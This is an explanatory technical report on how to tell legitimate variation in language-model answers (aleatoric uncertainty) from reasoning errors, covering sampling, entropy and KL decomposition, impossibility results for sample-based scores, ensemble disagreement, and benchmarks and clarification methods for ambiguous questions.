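# Distinguishing reasoning errors from aleatoric uncertainty in language-model outputs

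## What can vary and what can be wrong in a model's answer

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most systems pick each next piece of text partly at random, so asking the same question several times may produce different answers. This variation may be harmless when a question has more than one right answer. Statisticians call that situation *aleatoric uncertainty*, meaning that the true answers themselves vary and no further knowledge would narrow them to one. When a question has only one right answer, a model that gives two different answers is wrong at least once, often because of an error in its reasoning. The two situations can look alike to someone who sees only the answers. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

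Anyone deciding whether to trust a model's answer needs to distinguish legitimate variation from error. So does anyone training one model to check another's reasoning, because a checker that learns to treat legitimate variation as error will mark sound steps as wrong.

### How a model produces an answer

A model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. It uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 44 per cent for "all", 33 for "the", 15 for "your" and 8 for "that". The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until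 the model produces a token that marks the end.

Greedy decoding, the simplest method, picks the most likely token every time. Given the same model and the same preceding text, it always produces the same string. As Jurafsky and Martin note, that string tends to be generic and repetitive, so most systems use *sampling* instead. They choose each token at random according to its probability, so if "the" has a probability of one third, it is chosen about one time in three. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one different word near the start can lead to a different answer.

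A setting called *temperature* controls how often sampling picks less likely tokens. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying the softmax. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 44 to 59 per cent, and 0.1 raises it to 95. A temperature of 10 leaves the four words almost level, between 23 and 27 per cent. Lowering the temperature makes answers vary less but does not give the model any more information. If the most likely token begins a mistaken step, greedy decoding makes that mistake on every run. Users cannot always adjust the temperature. Anthropic tells developers to omit the setting when they call its model Claude Fable 5.2, and some values of the sampling settings return an error.

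Models that solve problems usually write out their working, called the *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, before giving the *final answer*. The trace may not accurately record how the model reached that answer. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual training for reasoning models rewards a correct answer whether or not the trace is valid. It also cites evidence that training on traces that make no sense can still improve performance. Sometimes the trace is not available. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, developers who use those models get at most a summary of the reasoning.

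### Two questions with the same spread

The following problem has several steps and one right answer. *A school buys 7 boxes of 12 pens, gives 59 pens to pupils and shares the rest equally among 5 classrooms. How many pens does each classroom get?* The school buys 84 pens and has 25 left after giving 59 to pupils, so each classroom gets 5. A model might answer 5 in 67 per cent of runs and 3 in the other 33 per cent.

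Suppose the same model is given the prompt *Name one princess in Frozen*, about the Disney film, and answers Elsa in 67 per cent of runs and Anna in 33 per cent. Both answers are right. The question comes from *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025), which presents sets of questions with several right answers and estimates the true distribution of those answers from how often facts occur together in text. Its data held 188 counts for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives the same 67 and 33 per cent.

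Percentages like these count answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are one answer. Differences in wording are weak evidence of whether the reasoning is sound. In an example from *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026), a model opens a passage with "At", which it gave a probability of only 0.252. This isn't an error, because other openings would have worked equally well.

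*Sampling spread* is how much a model's own answers vary over repeated runs, whatever the reason. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, trace variation to the input, the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training), the token probabilities and the way the software picks tokens. The usual measure of spread is *entropy*, the sum of −*p* log *p* over the probabilities *p* of the answers. It is zero when one answer is certain and, with natural logarithms, 0.69 when two answers are equally likely. In both the pens and the princesses examples, where the split is 67 to 33 per cent, it is 0.63.

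What separates the two cases is the distribution of true answers. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in that distribution. For the pens it is zero, because only 5 is right, and for the princesses it is 0.63. *Epistemic uncertainty* is the gap between the model's answer distribution and the true one, a gap that better knowledge or reasoning would close. Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, offer tomorrow's temperature as an example of the aleatoric kind. For the epistemic kind they asked the model GPT-4o mini for the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2. It answered 6, and the digit is 5. (Rounding to seven places does give 6, which may be where the answer came from.)

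Tomov and colleagues measure the gap by *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when they are the same. It is the average, over the true answers, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the model's. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) describes it as the extra bits needed to encode data from one distribution with a code designed for the other. In the pens example, the true probability of 5 is 1 and the model's is 0.67, so the divergence is the logarithm of 1/0.67, which is 0.40. Tomov and colleagues call the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts total uncertainty. The table shows the calculation for the two examples and for a case where the model nearly always gives one answer.

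| Question | Model's answers | Aleatoric uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty | Sampling spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pens | 5 (67%), 3 (33%) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Princess | Elsa (67%), Anna (33%) | 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Pens | 3 (99%), 5 (1%) | 0 | 4.61 | 0.06 |
| Princess | Elsa (99%), Anna (1%) | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.06 |

Sampling the model gives only the last column, and Tomov and colleagues prove that no calculation on the model's answer distribution alone can recover the other two. In the pens example, the model answers 3 on 99 per cent of runs. This is a *repeated error*, the same wrong answer on all or nearly all runs, and it produces almost no spread. In the bottom row, a model that nearly always answers Elsa is never wrong, yet its epistemic uncertainty is 0.89 because its answers depart from the proportions in the data. When a question has several right answers, the two distributions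 can differ without any answer being false.

### Two senses of "aleatoric"

Researchers use the word "aleatoric" in two senses. It can mean the spread in the true answers, which is zero for the pens, or the randomness that a fixed model shows when sampled, which is 0.63 for the pens.

The second sense comes from a standard formula, which *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) presents in its critique of the terminology. A researcher takes several versions of a model, each with parameters that fit the training data, and measures the entropy of each version's predictions. The average of those entropies is called "aleatoric", and the disagreement between versions is called "epistemic". With only one version, there is no disagreement to measure, so all the variation in its predictions counts as aleatoric, including variation caused by the model's mistakes. *TokUR* (2025) applies this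 formula token by token, averaging over randomly altered parameters. Grünefeld and colleagues describe aleatoric uncertainty as the irreducible difficulty of the task, but estimate it from one model's own probabilities. They use two measures, entropy and *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the chosen output. When *p* is 0.67, the second measure is 0.22, close to its maximum of 0.25.

*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) reverses these labels. It generates several clarified versions of a question and samples answers to each. It counts the average spread within a clarified version as epistemic and the rest of the total spread as aleatoric. No clarification would change the pen problem, so all of its 0.63 would be epistemic. If the princess question were clarified to ask for the elder or the younger princess, the answers might settle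 on Elsa and Anna respectively, and its 0.63 would be aleatoric. This use of the labels is much closer to the first sense, though a clarification may not remove all the ambiguity.

Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that popular definitions of aleatoric uncertainty contradict each other, as do those of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a learner has only two possibilities left, that an event is certain to happen or that it is certain not to. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining possibilities, but close to its minimum if the term means how many remain. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes a related point with a coin toss, which is random to most observers but predictable to one who knows the coin's full physical state. The two kinds of uncertainty can be clearly separated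 only after someone specifies what counts as known.

From here on, "aleatoric uncertainty" means spread in the true answers to a question as its author worded it, and "sampling spread" means the model's own variation. Keeping the wording fixed matters for questions that are merely vague. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example of asking what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word, where "anagram" and "dyslexia" are both valid answers. Tomov and colleagues leave such cases out of their definition because a follow-up question would clear them up. Under the definition used here, the spread between the two answers is aleatoric because the wording is fixed.

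### Errors in the reasoning

A *reasoning error* is a step that is false or does not follow from what comes before it. Suppose one of the runs ending in 3 has the steps 7 × 12 = 74, 74 − 59 = 15, and 15 ÷ 5 = 3. The multiplication is the error. The subtraction and division are correct, but they carry the error through to the answer.

Some reasoning errors don't harm the final answer. A model might write in its trace that twelve pens make a gross (a gross is 144) and still compute 84, 25 and 5 correctly. In this report, a reasoning error is *causal* if replacing it with a sound step would raise the chance of a correct final answer. The phrase "causal reasoning error" can also mean a mistake in reasoning about cause and effect, such as taking a correlation for a cause, but that isn't the meaning here.

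One can estimate the "chance" in this definition with *rollouts*, where each rollout is one sampled continuation from a given point to a final answer. Suppose 4 out of 100 rollouts reach the right answer after "7 × 12 = 74", and 96 out of 100 do after "7 × 12 = 84". The multiplication error is then clearly causal. Correcting the remark about the gross would barely change the share of rollouts that reach the right answer.

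Reasoning errors and aleatoric uncertainty can occur together. If the model sometimes named Olaf, the film's snowman, as a princess, its answers would mix legitimate variation with mistakes.

### Checking answers, and judging the checks

A *verifier* is a model or program that judges whether an answer, or a step towards it, is right. A *step verifier*, also called a process reward model, scores each step of a trace separately. A good step verifier would give "7 × 12 = 74" a score near zero without penalizing the subtraction.

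Two measures of quality recur. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match outcomes. If it is perfect, 70 per cent of the answers given with 70 per cent confidence are right, and the same holds at every other level. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking, as the chance that a score marks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Grünefeld and colleagues, who predicted errors from how uncertainty changes along a trace, reached an AUROC of 0.807 with the small model Qwen 2.5 on grade-school word problems. The same method and model scored 0.519 on a set of logic puzzles, barely better than guessing.

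A confidence score can be well calibrated without ranking right answers above wrong ones, and vice versa. If a model is right 67 per cent of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 67 per cent, it is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. If it instead gives every right answer 90 per cent and every wrong answer 80 per cent, it ranks them perfectly but is badly calibrated, because none of the answers given 80 per cent are right.

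### The order of work

The first check is how many right answers the question has, because the other checks depend on it. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that uncertainty scores predict errors better on unambiguous questions than on questions with several plausible answers. Once the right answers are known, the wrong ones can be sorted by whether they repeat, since more sampling can expose an occasional slip but will mostly reproduce a repeated error. The next task is to find the reasoning step that caused the error. It makes sense to train a step verifier only after that, because the verifier needs correct labels for individual steps. Someone who only has to tell a user how far to trust an answer can skip the verifier and report a calibrated probability.

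## Why repeated sampling cannot tell the two apart

Drawing more samples from a model gives a better estimate of how often it produces each answer, but no information about which answers are right. Tomov and colleagues proved that the spread of a model's answers is a useful sign of error if every question has exactly one right answer. They also proved that if some questions have several right answers, and nobody knows which questions those are, the same spread can come from a perfect model or a badly mistaken one.

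### Splitting the total uncertainty

Let *p*\* be the true distribution of answers to a question and *p* the model's distribution. The *cross-entropy* between them is the average of −log *p*(*y*) when the answers *y* follow the true distribution. It is large when the model gives little probability to answers that are often true. Writing log *p* as log *p*\* minus log(*p*\*/*p*) splits it into two sums:

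−Σ *p*\*(*y*) log *p*(*y*) = −Σ *p*\*(*y*) log *p*\*(*y*) + Σ *p*\*(*y*) log [*p*\*(*y*) / *p*(*y*)]

The left side is the total uncertainty, and the two sums on the right are the aleatoric and epistemic parts already defined.

Suppose a model gives answer A in 67 per cent of runs and answer B in 33 per cent. The table shows the split between reasoning error and aleatoric uncertainty for three possible truths, measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

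| What is true | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total | Sampling spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are both valid, in the proportions 67 to 33 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Only A is right | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Only B is right | 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.63 |

A hundred samples would contain about 67 As and 33 Bs in every row. A thousand would give a more precise estimate of those percentages but would not help identify which row applies.

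Knowing that the model is calibrated doesn't separate the two either. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) applies the same split to single-token predictions and shows that a fully calibrated model's average entropy equals its average total uncertainty. This gives the sum of the two parts but not the size of each. Suppose the model splits 67 to 33 between two answers on each of a hundred questions. If each question has one right answer, and the more common answer is right on 67 of them, the average epistemic uncertainty is 0.67 × 0.40 + 0.33 × 1.11, or 0.63, and the aleatoric part is zero. If both answers are valid in those proportions on every question, the aleatoric part is 0.63 and the epistemic part is zero. The model is calibrated in both cases. The paper also describes a more extreme case, a model that ignores the preceding text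 and always predicts each token at its overall frequency, which makes it perfectly calibrated even though it has learned almost nothing.

### When each question has one right answer

Most tests of uncertainty scores use questions with a single right answer, and the scores do well on them. Tomov and colleagues explain that this is because aleatoric uncertainty is zero for such questions, and epistemic uncertainty is −log of the probability the model assigns to the right answer.

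High entropy then guarantees a sizeable error. If a model's answers are spread out, no single answer, including the right one, can have a very high probability. With two possible answers and an entropy of 0.63, the most probable answer has a probability of 67 per cent. The right answer therefore has at most 67 per cent, and the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.40. This minimum falls as the number of possible answers grows, because the same entropy can come from one dominant answer and many rare ones. With ten possible answers and an entropy of 0.63, the most probable answer can have up to 88 per cent, and the minimum is only 0.13.

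Low entropy comes with a weaker guarantee, because the answer that has nearly all the probability may be wrong. When a model gives an answer in 99 per cent of runs, its epistemic uncertainty is 0.01 if the answer is right and at least 4.61 if it is wrong. The samples cannot rule out the second case, so the theorem uses the model's average loss (the average of −log of the probability it gives to the right answer) to limit how often that case can happen.

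Suppose the average loss over a large set of questions is 0.5. Each confident mistake has a loss of at least 4.61, so the model can make confident mistakes on at most 0.5/4.61, or about 11 per cent, of the questions. If the model is confident on 80 per cent of the questions, at least 86 per cent of its confident answers are right. If it is confident on only 20 per cent, the guaranteed share falls to 46 per cent, which is nearly useless.

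This guarantee applies to a set of questions as a whole, so the model could still repeat an error on any one of them. It also requires the average loss, which nobody can calculate without an answer key for at least a sample of the questions. So even in the favourable case, the guarantee depends partly on information from outside the model's answers.

### When the number of right answers is unknown

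A short proof shows that this breaks down for ambiguous questions. Any score calculated from an answer distribution *p* is the same whatever the true distribution is. The epistemic uncertainty is zero if the true distribution is *p* itself. But the only right answer might be the one to which *p* gives the lowest probability. With *K* possible answers, that probability is at most 1/*K*, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least log *K*. For the 67 to 33 model, these two cases are the top and bottom rows of the table, with epistemic uncertainties of 0 and 1.11.

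The result applies to entropy, the share of the most common answer, the gap between the top two answers and any formula that combines them. It doesn't apply to a score that also uses the wording of the question, the model's internal state or a source of facts.

It also depends on not knowing how much ambiguity there is. Tomov and colleagues point out that entropy would be informative again if every question were known to have several equally good answers, but low entropy would then indicate high epistemic uncertainty. If A and B are equally valid, a model that splits its answers 67 to 33 has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.06, while one that splits them 99 to 1 has 1.61, so the model with less spread is further from the truth. When some questions have one right answer and others have many, a user who sees low entropy can't tell whether it indicates low or high epistemic uncertainty.

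### Several models instead of one

One possible remedy is to measure how much several models disagree. The usual measure is *mutual information*, the entropy of the models' averaged prediction minus the average of their separate entropies. It is zero when all the models give the same distribution.

Suppose one model answers Elsa in 90 per cent of runs and Anna in 10 per cent, and another does the reverse. Their average is 50 to 50, and the mutual information, which measures their disagreement, is 0.37. If the two answers are equally valid, the averaged prediction is exactly right and its epistemic uncertainty is zero. If only Elsa is right, its epistemic uncertainty is 0.69, but the mutual information is still 0.37. More generally, Tomov and colleagues prove that however large the mutual information is, there is a true distribution that the averaged prediction matches perfectly.

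Disagreement between models still gives some information about their errors. In the example, each model is wrong about the proportions even when the average is right. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that the members' average epistemic uncertainty equals a disagreement term plus the epistemic uncertainty of the pooled prediction. If the pooling averages log probabilities, the disagreement term depends only on the models' predictions. In the example it is 0.51, so the two models' average error must be at least 0.51, whatever the true proportions are. Samples from one model can't establish this. But the minimum applies only to the separate models' average error, and the pooled prediction may have no error or a large one.

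Disagreement among models doesn't reveal errors they all share. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that these shared errors shrink faster than the disagreement as models grow, so disagreement reveals a larger fraction of the total error in ensembles of larger models. The size of this trend depends on their uncertain estimate of the irreducible loss, and they measured next-token predictions, not answers to questions.

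How much an ensemble's members disagree also depends on how the ensemble was made. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split one training run into several, they found that the later the split, the less the resulting models disagreed. By their fitted curve, splitting halfway through training removes about 63 per cent of the disagreement. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that disagreement can fall to zero while real uncertainty remains, if training drives every member to the same prediction. In another setting, where networks fit a fixed dataset exactly, their disagreement reflects the random values they started from, at a scale set by whoever trained them.

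Comparing different models can still reveal some mistakes that repeated sampling from one model misses. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that, among the 5 per cent of responses with the lowest sampling spread, models disagreed significantly more on the wrong ones than on the right ones. The difference shrank as the spread increased. Comparing models therefore seems most useful when one model's answers are consistent, and least useful when they vary, which is when someone would most want to separate ambiguity from error.

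### Testing the scores on ambiguous questions

To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with several right answers and a known distribution over those answers. They built two sets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, by adding estimated distributions to existing collections of questions.

First they had a language model rewrite each question to ask for exactly one answer, so that "What are the essential components of the fire triangle?" became "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?". They then searched English Wikipedia, divided into about 65 million short passages, for passages containing both a keyword from the question and one of the accepted answers. Such a passage may not support the answer. For example, a sentence calling Steve Jobs the chief executive of Apple doesn't state that he founded it. So another model, Gemma 3 12B, checked whether each passage supported the fact.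 They used the proportions of the resulting counts as the "true" distribution over answers. For the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. After dropping questions where any accepted answer had no matches, they had 468 questions in MAQA\* and 2,553 in AmbigQA\*.

Tomov and colleagues compared three families of uncertainty score. The consistency family uses the model's outputs and includes *semantic entropy*, which groups sampled answers by meaning before measuring their spread. Its three variants are based on the probability of the most likely answer, the relevance of individual words, and how far the model's answers shift when the prompt suggests one. The second family consists of *probes*, small predictors trained to estimate epistemic uncertainty from the model's internal activations. The third is the mutual information of an ensemble of three different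 models. They ran the tests on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. For comparison, they used TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with one right answer each.

The table gives the lowest and highest concordance across the six models. Concordance is the chance that a score correctly ranks two questions by their epistemic uncertainty. Guessing would give 0.5.

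| Score | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Likeliest answer's probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Word relevance | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Shift after a suggested answer | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Two-layer neural probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
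| Ensemble mutual information | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

The ensemble was the most dependable method on TriviaQA but no better than guessing on MAQA\*. Results on AmbigQA\* were somewhat higher, probably because many of its questions have one dominant answer. Within the two ambiguous sets, the scores got worse as the true entropy rose, and many of them ranked the most ambiguous questions in the wrong order.

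The problem was worse in larger models. Across four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the concordance of semantic entropy fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*, even though it rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA. Tomov and colleagues' explanation is that a small model often has not learned any of the answers and its guesses scatter, so high entropy still goes with missing knowledge. A larger model has learned the valid answers, so the variation in its answers is more likely to reflect real ambiguity. The tests don't include the much larger models of late 2026, but nothing in this trend suggests they would do better.

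Instruction tuning caused a separate difficulty because the tuned models gave a single answer to most questions, even ambiguous ones, which left hardly any spread to measure.

In an earlier study of the original MAQA questions, *MAQA*, Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) found that consistency between five responses predicted correctness about as well on questions with several answers as on questions with one, with average AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.79. Despite the apparent contradiction, this result and Tomov and colleagues' can both hold, because the studies differed in two ways. Yang and colleagues asked for *all* the answers at once, which removes most of the ambiguity because a question with three right answers has only one complete list of them. They also measured whether the answers were correct, whereas Tomov and colleagues measured whether the model's proportions matched the true ones. A model that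 always answers Elsa gives a correct answer, but its proportions have a large error. Yang and colleagues' result suggests that rewording a question to ask for every answer is an easy way to make consistency informative again.

### Whether mention counts are the true distribution

In the example "name one princess in Frozen", Elsa's probability of 67 per cent is based on how often Wikipedia passages state that each character is a princess. Treating this figure as the true probability of the answer is a choice, and an odd one, because the question doesn't involve a random draw.

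Tomov and colleagues defend the choice on the ground that a model with unlimited data would converge to the distribution of its training text, so the standard should come from that text. Models did match the counts more closely on questions about frequently mentioned facts. Counts from two other large text collections, RedPajama and the Pile, gave similar distributions, and the scores hardly changed when those counts replaced Wikipedia's. Tomov and colleagues also allowed for error in the counts by treating the true distribution as uncertain, and the scores got slightly worse. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026), which uses both sets, adds that counts don't depend on any model's predictions, and that the alternative, disagreement between human annotators, can mix ambiguity with annotators' mistakes. (The independence isn't complete, since Gemma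 3 12B both checked the Wikipedia passages and was one of the models under test. The other two collections had no such check.)

These checks show that the counts are stable, but not that frequency of mention is the right standard. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach these proportions as their data grows. For some questions, the proportions may matter and be wrong. How often writers mention a diabetes drug, for example, isn't how often doctors should prescribe it. For other questions, the proportions hardly matter. A model that named Elsa and Anna equally often would have an epistemic uncertainty of 0.06, yet no one would say it lacked knowledge about the film.

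The experiments are therefore good evidence that the scores don't track distance from mention frequencies, but weaker evidence about whether they track distance from the truth in a sense users would care about. The impossibility proof doesn't rely on the counts.

### The dispute over the two words

Some researchers think the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cause more problems than they solve. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the standard account in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), in which epistemic uncertainty can be reduced and aleatoric uncertainty can't. Researchers disagree about what counts as reducing uncertainty.

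Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. One school of thought calls the resulting error aleatoric because more data will never remove it, while another calls it epistemic because a more flexible model would. The distinction is even harder to draw in conversation. If a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, the answer depends on the country. The uncertainty is irreducible given only what the user has typed, but a follow-up question could remove it. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the estimates gave almost the same information.

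They propose that research on conversational systems should instead focus on what the user has left unspecified, what the system can learn by asking, and how it can describe the remaining possibilities in words. They base this on the conflicting definitions and on the claim that these categories are more useful to a chatbot's designer than two numbers. The correlations are weaker support than they look, because they show only that existing estimators fail to separate the two quantities, as one would expect from the impossibility result, and the quantities themselves may still differ.

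Young's proof strengthens the complaint about definitions. In an example with two sites, outcomes at site 0 are coin flips, and every outcome at site 1 equals the same hidden bit, 0 or 1. All the training data come from site 0, and the task is to predict an outcome at site 1. More data from site 0 will never help, so the uncertainty isn't epistemic under the common definition, which requires that more training data would remove it. But under the standard mutual-information measure all of it is epistemic, and a single observation at site 1 would remove it. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would reduce and a part that only a different source of data would reduce.

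Others keep the distinction but specify how uncertainty can be reduced. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* treats uncertainty as epistemic if some available experiment can reduce it, and counts asking the user a question as an experiment. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), Bickford Smith and colleagues would drop the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" because they think the terms have to cover too many different quantities. They still divide uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts, but only after specifying the loss to be minimized, the learning method and how new data will arrive. *JUCAL* (2026) defends the traditional terms, arguing that someone who knew the exact distribution of outcomes would have no epistemic uncertainty left and could change the aleatoric part only by reformulating the problem.

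The practical argument for separating the two kinds of uncertainty is that they call for different actions. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a system should ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous, and look up a missing fact or defer to someone else. The paper presents its proposed design as a position rather than an established result, because none of the agent systems it surveyed implements the design. By contrast, *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) drops the distinction, describing it as often unclear and irrelevant to many applications. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) also sets it aside, noting that the boundary depends on the setting.

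Nearly everyone on both sides accepts that "reducible" means nothing until someone says what may change, and they disagree mainly about whether the old terms are worth keeping after that. We can tell valid variation from error without settling this dispute, but we need to know which answers are right for the question as worded. The pens and princesses examples differ in which answers are right, whatever terms we use.

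### Information that breaks the tie

The answer distribution leaves out some information, such as the wording of the question. A person can often see from the wording that "name one princess" allows several answers and "how many pens" doesn't, and a trained classifier sometimes can too. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that uncertainty scores, even when combined, did not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, and that adding an ambiguity classifier improved error prediction on both ambiguous and unambiguous questions.

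Changing the input can also help. If adding a clarification to the prompt sharply reduces the spread of answers, the original wording probably caused much of it. Showing the model its first answer and asking for a second gives information about pairs of answers that the distribution of single answers doesn't contain.

The evidence on the model's internal activations is mixed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* cites work in which small probes separated questions nobody could answer from questions a larger model could answer, which suggests that the activations hold information missing from the outputs. On ambiguous questions, Tomov and colleagues trained some probes to estimate the amount of epistemic uncertainty, which reached a concordance of at most 0.65, and others only to tell high from low, which reached an AUROC of at most 0.71. The two sets of studies gave their probes different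 targets, and a probe may detect that a question is unanswerable without being able to measure how far a model's proportions are from the true ones.

The most direct source is a check on the answers, such as an answer key, a retrieved document, a program that tests the result or, for research, a benchmark with known exact probabilities. A calculator can check the answer to the pens problem, and a cast list can confirm both princess answers.

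## Checking whether the question has more than one right answer

Spread in a model's answers is evidence of error only when the question has one right answer, and the answers alone can't establish whether it does. For the pens problem, reading the question is enough to tell. Large collections of questions need a method that works without a person reading each one.

A question can have several right answers for two reasons. An *underspecified* question leaves out something that the answer depends on. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, give the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. An *open* question is clear but accepts any of several answers. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, give the example of asking for an animal that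 lives in the desert. A follow-up question would settle which film the user means, but a user who asks for a desert animal has no particular one in mind, so tests that work by clarifying the question can miss open questions.

Tang and colleagues also distinguish all the valid answers to a question from those a particular model can supply. A model that has learned about only one of the films will name the same actor on every run, so consistent answers don't show that a question has only one right answer. On AmbigQA, larger models could supply more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of the full set. Anyone marking answers right or wrong needs the full set, and a model's own list is likely to leave some out.

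### Varying one source at a time

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, look for the cause of the spread by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. They run three tests, with five answers in each:

- To test the wording, they have another model write five paraphrases of the question and take the greedy answer to each.
- To test the model's knowledge, they train five slightly different copies of the model and take each copy's greedy answer to the original question. The copies differ only in small sets of added weights, called LoRA adapters, which start from different random values.
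- To test the random choice of words, they sample five answers from one model at a temperature of 0.7, changing only the random seed.

After each test they calculate the semantic entropy of the five answers. The table gives the AUROC for predicting wrong answers from each entropy, on TriviaQA and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Questions | Model | Paraphrases | Changed weights | Random seed |
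|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 27B | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

On TriviaQA, varying the paraphrase and varying the random seed both helped predict wrong answers. When entropy was low across both paraphrases and seeds, 17 per cent of answers were wrong, compared with 83 per cent when both entropies were high. Changing the weights did not help, perhaps because the five copies were too similar to disagree after one pass of light training.

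The two GSM8K rows show poor results and are too unreliable to support any claim about reasoning. Two of the results are well below 0.5, which means that Gemma's wrong answers usually varied less than its right ones. Taparia and colleagues conclude that reasoning failures come mostly from confident but mistaken working. Repeated errors would fit that conclusion, but their calibration figures suggest a different problem. They rescaled each entropy into a predicted failure rate, and for Gemma's paraphrase score the prediction missed the actual rate by an average of 0.92. A gap that large is possible only if the predicted rate was close to zero where nearly every answer failed, or the reverse. Either the software marked many right answers wrong, or it treated solutions that reach the same number as different answers.

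The three entropies don't add up to a total. Taparia and colleagues acknowledge that the sources interact, because an ambiguous question can spread the model's probabilities over several readings and so raise both the random-seed score and the paraphrase score. Each entropy also describes a different set of answers, so adding them would count some of the spread twice and miss some of it.

Sensitivity to paraphrase is also a doubtful measure of ambiguity. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning, so a paraphrase of the Jungle Book question still leaves the film unspecified. A model that always assumes the 1967 film will give the same answer to all five versions and score zero. The opposite mistake appears in the paper's own example, which asks which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10 December 1993. That question has one right answer, but its "input uncertainty" is 0.72. The score measures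 how easily the model's answer changes when the question is reworded, which is useful for predicting errors but doesn't show how many right answers the question has.

### Comparing clarified versions

A clarification changes the meaning by choosing one reading. Hou and colleagues proposed a method based on this in 2024, which Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, describe and extend. One model writes several clarified versions of a question, and the model under test answers each version several times. The entropy *H* of all the answers *Y* then splits exactly into two parts, where *C* is the clarification:

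*H*(*Y*) = [*H*(*Y*) − average *H*(*Y* | *C*)] + average *H*(*Y* | *C*)

As in the clarification method described earlier, the spread between versions (the part in brackets) counts as ambiguity, and the average spread within a version (the last term) counts as missing knowledge.

Walha and colleagues use the question "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", which could refer to a team or a player. Suppose the model always answers "the New York Yankees" to the team version and "Yogi Berra" to the player version. With equal weight on the two versions, the total entropy is 0.69, all of it due to the difference between versions. If the model instead answers the player version with Berra in 67 per cent of runs and Joe DiMaggio in 33 per cent, the total rises to 1.01. The difference between versions still contributes 0.69. The other 0.32 is the average entropy within each version, which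 is zero for the team version and 0.63 for the player version.

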